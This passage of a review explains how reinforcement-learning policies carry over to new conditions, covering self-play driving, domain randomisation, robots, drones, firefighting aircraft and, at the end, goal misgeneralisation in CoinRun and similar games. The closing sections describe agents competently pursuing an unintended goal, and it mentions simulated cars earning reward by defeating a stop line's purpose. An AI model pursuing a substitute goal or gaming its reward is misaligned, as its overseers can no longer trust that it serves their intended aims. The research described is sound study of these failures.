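The third set of tests involved pedestrians at crosswalks. When a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped in 14% of cases, drove across the crosswalk behind them in 71%, and drove across in front of them in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind the pedestrian as yielding, which gives a total of 85%.

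The reward had no term for giving way to pedestrians, and the policy's input did not label them, so they appeared as small, slow objects. Passing behind a pedestrian looks like ordinary collision avoidance. Stopping for one who is waiting is closer to courtesy, but it may also be practical, because the simulated pedestrians crossed on fixed paths without reacting to traffic, and one near the kerb could move into the road at any moment.

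### Can the Tartu study settle whether Gigaflow replicates?

The two studies differ too much for a score of 29 against 93 to count as a failed replication. Sisask and colleagues say they weren't trying to reproduce Gigaflow's benchmark scores.

| | Gigaflow | Tartu Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training roads | 128 altered versions of eight CARLA maps | One map of Tartu, with 436 km of lanes |
| Adjustable weights in the network | 6 million | 638,000 |
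| Simulated driving experience | About 9,500 years | 57 years |
| Longest training episode | 6 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Moving and parked agents per scene | Up to 150 | 32, plus up to 48 stationary vehicles |

The map matters most for the CARLA scores. Sisask and colleagues suspect that their policy sometimes stopped halfway round tight bends because it had not encountered such bends in Tartu. The amount of training may matter too, since Gigaflow mastered many of its harder manoeuvres only after 90 million km or more. Sisask and colleagues list longer training and larger networks as ways to close the gap, although larger networks made little difference in their early experiments. Gigaflow's policy could also observe random variations in its vehicles' steering and acceleration, which were hidden from the Tartu policy.

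Gigaflow's behaviour at stop signs is especially hard to interpret. It committed almost no stop-sign violations in CARLA. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list a penalty for running stop signs in their main text, but their appendix describes the same term as a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light. If the main text is right, Gigaflow learned to stop at stop signs because it was penalised for running them. If the appendix is right, stopping may have emerged, or it may reflect how the researchers translated CARLA's signs into the policy's input. Sisask and colleagues noticed the same conflict and could not be sure that their reward matched Gigaflow's.

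Their policy also depended heavily on other drivers' cooperation. On CARLA routes, it sometimes tried to pass a car while another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved again. In self-play, the other driver runs the same policy and can help resolve the standoff, but CARLA's scripted cars did not. The racing drones had a similar weakness when they trained with fixed partners and then met different ones.

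### Adding half an hour of human driving

*SPACeR* (2025) criticises pure self-play for this kind of mismatch, because policies that maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people. It therefore ties the policy to a large model trained on human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) investigated how little human driving data would be enough.

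They first trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. This imitator was a poor driver, reaching its goal without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of tests. The researchers then froze it and trained a separate policy by self-play, using the training objective

L = L_RL + λ · KL(imitator ‖ policy)

The algorithm minimises L. L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning term. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the imitator's in the same situation. It is zero when they match and grows when the policy gives a low probability to an action the imitator is likely to take. The factor λ, here 0.075, sets the weight of the KL term. The only rewards were 1 point for reaching the goal and minus 1 for colliding or leaving the road.

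Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 recorded scenarios held out of training, with every other road user repeating its recorded movements. Policies trained by pure self-play collided in 2.1% of scenarios. The rate was 0.7% with 30 minutes of human driving data and 0.6% with 3 hours. With 30 hours it was 0.8%, so the extra data did not reduce collisions further.

The collisions were also milder. The share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The policy also drove less hurriedly, taking an average of 6.4 seconds per episode instead of 3.8. The researchers report from their videos that it left longer gaps and gave way more at junctions, but they did not count how often.

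The headline result leaves out that, with 30 minutes of human data, the policy left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%. This offset the drop in collisions, so the share of scenarios it finished without colliding or leaving the road was almost unchanged, at 96.8% against 96.7%. The change is still worthwhile if the collisions it avoids are the dangerous ones. However, in the 200 hardest interactive scenarios, the policy was at fault in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases, and the replayed humans could not respond to it as real ones would.

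### Changing the other road users

In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to improve self-play by making the surrounding traffic more confusing. In each training episode, half the agents drove normally, while the rest, called probing agents, earned a bonus for making their neighbours less certain what to do.

To estimate an agent's uncertainty U, the researchers ran its network five times with random parts switched off and measured how much the results disagreed. A probing agent's bonus was the average increase in U among its three nearest neighbours since the previous step:

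bonus = ⅓ Σ [U_j(t) − U_j(t−1)]

The bonus depends on the increase in a neighbour's confusion, so a probing agent can't collect it by staying near a neighbour that is already confused. As the normal drivers learn to handle one awkward situation, the probing agents have to find another. After training, every agent drives in the normal role.

Compared with ordinary self-play, the score rose from 99.29% to 99.41% on Waymo scenarios, from 97.97% to 99.12% on nuPlan, and from 78.03% to 82.39% on Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded traffic. The policy had trained only on Waymo data, so the gains were largest on the least familiar scenarios.

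It is hard to tell how much safer these gains make the driving. Marvi and colleagues define the score as the share of runs that reach the goal without a collision, yet they also report a collision rate of 9.53% on nuPlan. If both figures described the same runs, the score could not exceed 90.47%. The two figures presumably measure different things. On Waymo, the collision rate rose from 1.92% to 2.25%.

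Their comparison also casts some doubt on whether Gigaflow's random reward weights work well in general. A policy with three randomised weights scored 94.70% on Waymo, well below ordinary self-play. But that policy trained for 1.5 billion steps, compared with Gigaflow's trillion, and learning many driving styles at once may take longer.

In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the traffic more varied by training pedestrians and cyclists alongside the cars, with rewards and ways of moving suited to each. They also doubled a car's collision penalty for hitting a pedestrian. On InterPlan, a benchmark with jaywalkers, roadworks and accident sites, the resulting policy scored 67.50 on the official 80 scenarios, compared with 54.19 for a version trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. On a larger set of 335 scenarios, the scores were closer, at 70.14 and 66.65.

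The simulated pedestrians also walked in groups, and did so more as the crowd grew, although they were not rewarded for it. Chang and colleagues compared them only with pedestrians who stood still. Walkers who ignored one another would have been a better comparison, because people heading along the same pavement often end up close together and facing the same way.

Self-play doesn't always bring a measurable benefit. In *DriveZero* (2026), a self-play policy performed about as well on average as one trained as a single car among recorded and scripted traffic, even though the self-play policy had twice as many training updates.

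### Which conventions does self-play produce?

An older experiment helps explain why the Tartu cars avoided collisions but ignored the stop lines. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020), Pal, Philion and colleagues rewarded simulated cars for reaching a destination quickly and smoothly without colliding or leaving the road. They did not reward the cars for keeping to lanes, using traffic signals or respecting right of way. The cars still learned to keep to lanes and use the signals, and at a junction the first car to arrive left first about 85% of the time.

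A car on its own did not need the signals and ignored them. Cars obeyed them more as traffic became denser and as the researchers added noise to the simulated laser sensors. A driver with a perfect view can often cross safely on red, so it benefits less than a driver with a poor view from a signal that everyone else is following. The Tartu policy had a perfect view of the cars around it, which may be one reason it did not need the stop lines.

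Even when a convention did emerge, it wasn't necessarily the human one. Pal and colleagues gave the cars each signal as one of three numbers with no assigned colour, so they had to watch every trained policy to work out which number meant stop. On a one-way highway, the faster cars settled in the right-hand lane, the reverse of the custom in countries that drive on the right.

Self-play is therefore likely to produce habits that help the drivers who follow them, such as avoiding collisions, merging in turn and getting into the correct lane before a turn. Drivers also gain from agreeing on which side of the road to use or which signal means stop, but nothing in the reward favours the conventions people use. A full stop at an empty junction wastes time and earns no reward, so self-play doesn't encourage it. Nor does it encourage cars to obey a give-way sign if they can avoid each other just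 as well without it.

In work on the newest systems, Chang and colleagues warn that right-of-way conventions missing from the rewards may not emerge, and Marvi and colleagues say their policy may not keep to its lane or respect right of way for the same reason. Designers can add the missing rules to the reward or use human driving as a guide, as Cornelisse and colleagues did. A rule that is easy to explain can still be difficult to add. Sisask and colleagues, for example, have not yet found a general way for a program to decide whether a car gave way at a stop line.

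## Why does trained behaviour carry over, and where does it stop?

The robots, drones and simulated cars described so far kept their skill in some conditions they were not trained in and lost it in others. A controller with a single adjustable number can reproduce both results.

### A controller with one number

Suppose a vehicle has drifted x metres from the middle of its lane. At each step the policy outputs a steering correction u, and the vehicle responds with strength b, so the next error is

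x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t)

The policy is u = −k·x, where training sets k. Substituting gives x(t+1) = (1 − bk)·x(t), so each step multiplies the error by 1 − bk. The error shrinks whenever bk lies between 0 and 2.

Training uses vehicles with b between 0.85 and 1.15. The table gives the size of the error after ten steps, as a multiple of its starting size, for two values of k that training might produce.

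| Response strength b | In the training range? | Policy with k = 1 | Policy with k = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Yes | Almost 0 | 0.0003 |
| 1.15 | Yes | Almost 0 | 0.63 |
| 1.2 | No | Almost 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.8 | No | 0.11 | About 1,400 |
| 2.2 | No | 6.2 | About 24,000 |

With k = 1, the policy works for every b between 0 and 2, although training covered less than a sixth of that span. Feedback makes this possible, because the policy responds to the result of each correction and doesn't need the value of b. At b = 1.8, the first correction overshoots, and a car that was 1 metre too far left ends up 0.8 metres too far right. The next correction reduces the error to 0.64 metres, and the error keeps shrinking until the car settles. A policy that had memorised one correction for b = 1, made it and stopped would leave the car permanently 0.8 metres off.

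The policy with k = 1.7 also brings the error towards zero on every training vehicle. Both policies always pass a test that requires the error to fall below 1% of its starting value within 200 steps. But the second policy fails once b exceeds about 1.18, just past the end of the training range. Policies that do equally well in training can therefore have very different margins beyond it. Checking the error after ten steps would have given some warning, since at b = 1.15 the second policy still has 63% of it left.

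With k = 0.5, the policy copes with any b up to 4, but it corrects errors more slowly on an ordinary vehicle with b = 1. It only halves the error at each step, whereas k = 1 removes it in one step.

The example makes the policy's task easier by letting it measure its error exactly. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a classic control problem in which the controller gets a noisy reading of only one of the two quantities that matter. Their learned controller came within 8.3% of optimal performance, but the system would become unstable if its response to commands grew by 1.1% or fell by 3.7%. Controllers that observe the full state have provably good margins in this kind of problem, so the narrow margin comes from the missing information. Venkataraman and Seiler widened the margin by randomly disturbing the commands during training.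 Larger disturbances increased the controller's tolerance but worsened its performance.

### Domain randomisation

Training an agent for longer in the same conditions does not widen the range of changes it can handle. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019), an agent trained for three times as many episodes on one version of a simulated system did no better on altered versions, and sometimes did worse.

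Domain randomisation changes the conditions instead. The simulator draws new physical parameters for each episode, and training looks for the one policy with the lowest average cost over all of them:

minimise over k: the average of C(k, b), with b drawn from a chosen distribution D

In the lane example, suppose the designers widen the range of b to between 0.5 and 1.5. With k = 1.7, the error grows without limit for every b above 1.18. The long-run cost at those values is infinite, which makes the average cost over the whole range infinite too, so training has to produce a smaller k.

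In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe randomisation in the same way for linear systems, where it acts like a requirement that the controller be stable across the sampled region but imposes no such requirement outside it. They also proved that, as engineers collect more data about the real system, a randomised controller approaches the best possible one as fast as any method can, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that engineers narrow the sampled range as their uncertainty shrinks. With little data, designing for the worst case can work better. They write that how to choose the range in general "remains poorly understood".

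*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) presents a newer algorithm that keeps the controller stable at every step of training while the average cost falls. Neither result covers a neural network that controls a walking robot, so the evidence for most of the systems in earlier sections has to come from experiments.

The Tartu driving study's finding matches the lane example almost exactly. Sisask and colleagues multiplied each simulated car's steering and acceleration commands by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Policies trained without these factors made no meaningful progress in the CARLA simulator because they steered too much or too little. Cars in CARLA respond to commands in more complex ways than those in the training simulator, and varying the commands by up to 10% was apparently enough to prepare the policies for the difference.

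The researchers' Transformer receives only the current state of the road, so it can't have estimated a car's steering factor from how the car responded earlier. Randomisation presumably pushed it towards corrections that work for a range of steering factors, as a wider range of b rules out k = 1.7. Sisask and colleagues give no scores for the failed versions, so it isn't clear how much each cause contributed.

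Randomisation mainly protects against the kind of change that training included. *safe-control-gym* (2021) compared controllers on a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. A policy trained with disturbed commands performed well when commands were noisy but less well when the pole's length changed. Varying the pole's length in training improved performance at new lengths. Controllers built on a mathematical model of the cart were less affected by a wrong pole length than the learned policies, even though the model was inexact.

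### A spacecraft that needed randomisation

Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, trained controllers with and without randomised dynamics. Their simulated spacecraft descends from 93 km to 10 km and slows from 7,378 metres per second to about 150. The controllers use two flaps and a set of thrusters to hold three angles close to their commanded values. The researchers compared them with an industry-standard controller whose settings change with speed and air pressure.

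At first, the researchers varied the flight path but kept the vehicle and its starting attitude constant, and the best learned controller beat the standard one. When they changed the starting attitude, its performance deteriorated, and they could not guarantee stability even for small changes. It also performed worse than the standard controller when they rotated the vehicle's distribution of mass.

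The result was reversed when the flaps responded slowly. The standard controller's performance dropped sharply once the flaps' response speed fell below 14 radians per second, less than half the normal 30, while the purely learned controllers were consistently more robust. No training run had included slow flaps, but Fabisch and colleagues suspect that the random actions used for exploration during training had a similar effect. The same controller thus tolerated a large change in one condition but only a small change in another, and its training score did not indicate either limit.

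The researchers then randomised the starting attitude by 5 degrees and the mass by 20%, along with the mass distribution and flap speed. They tested the resulting controllers on 100 randomly drawn vehicles.

| Controller | Completed descents | Typical (median) error in angle of attack | Error exceeded 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79% | 0.05° | 2.96° |
| Standard plus learned correction | 93–94% | 0.05–0.07° | 0.59–0.83° |
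| Learned only | 98–100% | 0.10–0.12° | 0.80–0.86° |

The learned controllers completed more descents and made fewer large errors than the standard controller, but their typical error was about twice as large and they used the flaps and thrusters more. Choosing a smaller k involves the same trade-off.

This is strong evidence that randomisation fixes failures inside a declared range, but much weaker evidence about vehicles outside it, because the test vehicles came from within that range. Flap speed may be an exception. Fabisch and colleagues say they restricted training to between 25 and 30 radians per second, because the full range made some tasks too hard, but still tested down to 12. If that applies to the controllers in the table, part of their success was extrapolation.

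### Working out hidden properties from experience

Some differences are too large for any fixed correction. Suppose half the vehicles have b = 1 and the other half, whose steering is wired backwards, have b = −1. Any k that shrinks the error on one kind makes it grow on the other, so averaging over both kinds cannot help.

A policy that remembers its previous step can handle both. After one correction it can compute

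b = (x(t+1) − x(t)) / u(t)

and then choose u = −x/b, which removes the error at the next step. The first correction may go the wrong way, but it reveals which kind of vehicle the policy is steering. Real sensors are noisy and real systems have many hidden properties, so a practical policy needs more than one step of history.

ANYmal's controller receives the last two seconds of readings from the robot's body, as 100 sets of 60 numbers. To measure how much this history matters, Lee and colleagues ran an ablation study, in which researchers remove or weaken one part of a system to see what changes. They trained each version five times and ran 100 simulated trials per test.

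The length of the history made little difference on a uniform slope but a great deal of difference on steps. Controllers with short histories failed especially often when the hind legs reached the step, by which time their input no longer included the front legs' contact with it. When the researchers pushed the robot sideways with a force of 50 newtons for five seconds, the controller with two seconds of history strayed 35.5% less than one that had only the latest reading.

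Another test suggests that the controller's history contains information about the ground's friction. The network that reconstructs the robot's surroundings from the controller's activity also estimated friction as the robot crossed a wet whiteboard. The estimate fell as soon as the first foot slipped and rose again about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground. The controller's history is about that long, so the slips had presumably just left its input.

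### Teachers and curricula

A history of readings is useful only if the controller can learn to use it during training. When Lee and colleagues trained a controller with a history of 20 sets of readings directly by reinforcement learning, it could neither walk on a slope nor cross a step. They avoided this problem by training two networks, one after the other.

The first network, the teacher, received information that only a simulator can supply, including the exact shape of the ground, the friction, the contact forces at the feet and any push on the body. With that information it learned to walk in about 12 hours. The second network, the student, received only the readings available on the real robot. It practised in simulation, and at each moment the training algorithm compared its output with what the teacher would have done. The student minimised

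L = (teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's summary − student's summary)²

where the summary is a set of numbers in which the teacher encodes the ground and contacts. To match it, the student has to infer those properties from its history. Dropping the second term made little difference on slopes or under pushes, but lowered the success rate on steps.

The student controlled the robot during training, so it reached the states that its own mistakes led to and learned the teacher's response to those too. If it had trained only on demonstrations of a good teacher walking, it would have had few examples of a robot about to fall.

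Both networks also trained on a curriculum, a sequence of scenarios whose difficulty changes as the agent improves. The algorithm scored each terrain by how often the robot moved in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 metres per second, and favoured terrains with scores between 50% and 90%. Teachers that trained on randomly chosen terrain instead had significantly lower success rates on the test terrains. Many of their training terrains were too hard, so the robot fell early and learned little.

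These ablations explain how the controller learned to handle slopes, steps and pushes, all of which were part of its training. Nobody repeated the ablations in mud or snow. History and the curriculum plausibly contributed to the field results too, but the experiments don't establish this.

Drone racing is a more direct test, because the researchers tried each training method on new tracks. In *Environment as Policy*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024) started every policy on the same eight-gate oval. Their own method used a second learning agent, which moved the gates between rounds of training and earned the most reward for tracks that were harder than average for the racing policy but not among the hardest 10%.

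| Training method | New tracks completed in simulation (of 6) |
|---|---|
| The oval only | 0 |
| Gates moved at random | 2 |
| ANYmal's method of choosing terrain, applied to gates | 2 |
| Gates moved by the second agent | 6 |

Every method succeeded either always or never on each track, so the results are closer to six observations than to hundreds. The policy from the last row then flew a real drone, guided by motion-capture cameras, for nine laps on each of the six tracks and completed all 54. It was sometimes much slower than a policy trained on the same track, taking 10.2 seconds instead of 7.4 on the most twisting one, but it was faster on two others.

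Curricula do not always help. In the re-entry study, three ways of choosing which vehicles to practise on did no better than choosing them at random, and starting with the hardest did worst of the three. A curriculum seems to matter most when random scenarios are so difficult that an untrained agent learns nothing from them, as on ANYmal's steeper terrain.

### New conditions that look familiar

A policy responds to its observations, and a new condition may produce observations much like those in training. ANYmal's controller seems to have handled the robot's load as a familiar kind of push, and dense vegetation likewise registered as a force against the direction of travel.

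Wang and colleagues gave their racing policy an input with the same advantage. The policy receives the position of the next gate relative to the drone, and the position of the following gate relative to the next one. It gets no map or count of gates. A new track is therefore a sequence of short flights between gates, many of which resemble flights from training. The policy trained only on the oval had the same input and still failed everywhere, so the input helps only if training has included enough kinds of turn.

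The researchers also moved two of the gates during the race, which never happened in training. A moving gate looks like a stationary one at any instant, and the policy kept correcting its course towards the gate's current position. It completed every run when the gates moved at 0.6 metres per second over a range of 2 metres either side. But like the lane-keeping policy, it failed abruptly with further change, and its success rate fell to 31% when the speed rose to 0.75 metres per second.

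Familiar observations can also mislead. ANYmal would walk off a cliff because the ground near the edge feels like any other flat ground.

### Varied opponents

Other agents are part of the environment too, and a policy can come to depend on how they behave. This happened with racing drones that trained with fixed partners. Training against a changing pool of opponents made the drones less dependent on how others behaved.

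Self-play driving gets its variety from random reward weights, and Sisask and colleagues checked whether different weights produced different drivers. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in 49% of collisions. If the simulator pairs cars at random, such cars should appear in only 19% of pairs, so the weights did create some reckless drivers for the others to train with. The penalty for leaving the road produced less variety, because cars avoided the edge equally well at all weights above 0.25, which is three-quarters of the range.

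Varying the weights gave the Tartu policy practice with careless drivers, but none with drivers who don't respond at all, like the scripted cars that left it stuck in CARLA.

### Training on one scenario

In *Brittle by Design*, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) tested how much the choice of training scenario matters. They trained policies to coordinate ten firefighting aircraft in a simulator from the German Aerospace Center. Every ten minutes, the policy assigns each aircraft one of 17 tactics, such as protecting urban areas or building a line around the fire. One scenario is based on the January 2025 Palisades fire in California, and another is a hypothetical fire in the Pyrenees.

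A mission's score is 1 minus the average of four kinds of damage, each measured as a share of the worst possible, with another 1 deducted if the fire leaves the map. A score near 1 means little damage, and a negative score means the fire escaped. The researchers tested every policy on the same 1,000 fires at each site, including Salamis, a Greek island where no policy had trained.

| Policy | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
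|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed tactics | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

Skill carried over from the Pyrenees, by far the hardest site, to the easier ones, but not from Palisades, the easiest, to the harder ones. The policy trained on Palisades contained 98.1% of fires there but only 6.2% in the Pyrenees, where random tactics contained 5.5%. On Salamis it scored below random tactics. The policy trained in the Pyrenees kept about three-quarters of the possible advantage over random tactics when it moved to Palisades. The paper's text at one point describes its shortfall there as statistically insignificant, but the paper's table gives p = 0.0012, which is significant.

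Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that Palisades is too forgiving to teach good tactics, since even random ones usually work. They may be right, but the containment rates don't clearly support this. Training raised containment by about ten percentage points over random tactics at both sites, from 87.9% to 98.1% in Palisades and from 5.5% to 15.5% in the Pyrenees. By that measure, better tactics changed the outcome about equally often at each site. The researchers also trained only one policy per arrangement, so their significance tests account for random variation between fires but not between training runs. Three sites with one run each are enough to show that transfer can be lopsided, but not that training on the hardest scenario is a reliable rule.

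Training on both sites at once worked best for the same budget of 150,000 episodes. A policy trained for 75,000 episodes in Palisades and then 75,000 in the Pyrenees scored 0.941 in Palisades, no better than the policy that had never trained there. It had probably forgotten most of what it had learned in Palisades.

A policy could also be brittle within a single site. In the main experiments, each fire started at a random point in an area of 4 square kilometres. A policy trained in the Pyrenees with every fire starting at the centre of that area scored 0.927 when fires started there and −0.069 when the starting point varied.

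The researchers then made the weather 5°C hotter, drier and 20% windier, without retraining. In Palisades, the score of the policy trained on both sites fell from 0.973 to 0.380, while that of the fixed tactics fell from 0.853 to 0.148. The policy's lead over the fixed tactics roughly doubled, which on its own would suggest that the policy generalises well, but the drop in its score suggests that it would be unreliable in a heatwave.

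### Do neural networks only interpolate?

Neural networks can handle scenarios outside the range of their training data, contrary to the common claim that they only interpolate, or work only within that range. Grooten and colleagues' racing policies completed nearly every lap with engine power and mass outside the trained range, and the re-entry controllers coped with slow flaps after training at a single flap speed.

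The claim is more accurate when stated in terms of the network's inputs. In the lane example with k = 1 and b = 1.8, a car that starts 1 metre off-centre produces errors of 1, −0.8, 0.64 and so on. If training included starting errors of up to 1 metre on either side, all of these inputs are within the training range, even though the vehicle is new. At b = 2.2 the errors grow instead, and after ten steps the input is 6.2 metres, which never occurred in training. The linear policy would still output a proportionate correction, but a neural network's output could be almost anything. When feedback starts to fail, it can therefore push the inputs outside the training range, which makes recovery less likely.

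This version explains many of the successes, including ANYmal under load and the drones on new tracks, but it is difficult to test. ANYmal's history alone consists of 6,000 numbers. With that many, sensor noise is enough to put almost every new input outside the convex hull of the training inputs, even on terrain the controller has practised on. By that definition, the network extrapolates all the time, whether it succeeds or fails.

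A looser definition, which only requires inputs to be similar to those in training, depends on someone specifying in advance what counts as similar. Physical closeness is a poor guide. The firefighting policy failed on fires that started a short distance from the one it had practised on, and the re-entry controller became unreliable after small changes in its starting attitude. In the lane example, both policies trained on the same vehicles, yet one fails less than 3% beyond the top of the training range and the other still works 50% beyond it.

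## Is a competent agent in a new setting still pursuing the intended goal?

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen video games, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the episode. After training, the agents reached the coin reliably. The researchers then moved it to random positions. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

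An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the right-hand end behave identically on every training level. Both earn 10 points, so the reward favours neither, however long training continues.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this situation goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two reward functions if both have the same optimal policies in every training scenario. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method could produce any agent that performs optimally in such an environment, it may produce one that pursues the unintended goal, and does very badly on the intended one, once the scenarios change.

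The proof shows only that the wrong goal is possible. Real training methods make some policies more likely than others. Langosco and colleagues expect these methods to favour goals that are easier to learn than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback. Running right, for example, is presumably easier to learn than recognising a coin a few pixels wide.

### A wrong goal or a lost skill?

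An agent can also miss the coin because it can no longer play. In slides about their work, Langosco and colleagues produce this failure by changing the contrast of the agent's input image. They use the term goal misgeneralisation only when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward.

To make this precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in a run:

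p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without reference to any goal. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or device was before anyone watched the run. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

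Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on paths through a 20-by-20 grid. When the goal had moved and the path led efficiently to its old position, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. This is a fairly easy test, because the researchers scripted the paths. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the conclusion about CoinRun rests on observing the agents, not on the formula.

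The definition also doesn't specify how low a "low" reward is, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. Friedl and colleagues' newer definition requires the policy to be "very suboptimal" for the intended goal, which doesn't give a threshold either.

How to repair an agent depends on whether it lacks competence or pursues the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy that plans with a learned model of how the world responds and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is wrong, a better world model could make the policy more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

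### How much variety does training need?

Langosco and colleagues trained more CoinRun agents, placing the coin at random in some levels. Random placement in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures, and higher percentages reduced them further.

The amount of variation needed in training depends on the task. In one maze experiment, a simulated mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner ignored the cheese when it was elsewhere. Researchers then gradually enlarged the region around the corner where cheese could appear in training. Performance on fully random positions improved, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

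An agent can also learn to pursue a useful step towards the intended goal instead of the goal itself. In a game called Keys and Chests, agents earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

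### Why a correct reward is not enough

The reward was correct in all of these games. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin loses reward, whereas the simulated cars that swung round the end of a stop line earned more reward by defeating the line's purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to feedback that is accurate but incomplete, because several goals fit all of it.

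The clearest example from Shah and colleagues is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It earned points for visiting the correct next sphere and lost points for a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept losing points, even though its input included the reward it had just received. It scored far worse than a random policy. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck.

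In another of their games, longer episodes alone were enough to make agents pursue the wrong goal. Agents collected apples, worth 1 point each, and lost a point when a monster caught them. They could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters but earned no points. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often gone after the first 25 steps, but these agents kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes switched to apples.

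Shah and colleagues add to the definition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, by which they mean that a little further tuning would be enough for it to perform well. They caution that they designed many of their examples to display the problem, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is.

### Colour, shape and a thousand agents

An observer may see that an agent is pursuing an unintended goal but misidentify that goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, excluding those in which the line blocked the way, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The obvious reading is that the agent had learned to pursue the colour rather than the shape.

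Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested that reading with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million episodes. They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. So they built a simpler maze where both objects stayed visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets both the network's starting weights and the training levels.

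Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. This is because a yellow pixel has high red and green values and no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on the green channel will treat a green line much like the yellow line it trained on, while for one that relies on the red channel, the yellow gem is a better match.

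If this account is right, an agent's choice between a red and a green line should predict its choice between a red line and a yellow gem. On plain black backgrounds, the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. Some agents did not fit any simple account. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

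Two agents that differ only in their random training seed can have the same training score and the same skill in a new maze, yet choose different objects there. Testing one trained agent therefore doesn't settle what the same training procedure will produce next time.

### Training on the levels that separate the goals

If rare levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, training could focus on those levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how to find them without knowing the substitute in advance.

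In one example, a mouse in a maze earns 1 point for finding cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always runs to that corner scores at least 0.99 on average. Training never reaches a perfect score, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best possible one, a mouse that ignores cheese can count as successfully trained. In levels with the cheese elsewhere, the same mouse may score close to zero. The researchers' first theorem generalises this example. When the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute is no larger than the training's margin of error, a policy that pursues the substitute can count as successfully trained.

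Their remedy replaces average reward with regret:

regret = best possible return in a level − return the policy achieves there

A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the policy's regret is high, and the policy trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise the mouse's regret by placing the cheese away from the corner, and it keeps supplying such levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Choosing levels with low scores would work less well, because unsolvable levels have low scores but no regret.

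Under the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable also has a return within that margin of the best under any mix of the levels. Current algorithms only approximate this. Ordinary domain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed mix, needed about 10% distinguishing levels to work in two of the three test games and about 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The strongest combination worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

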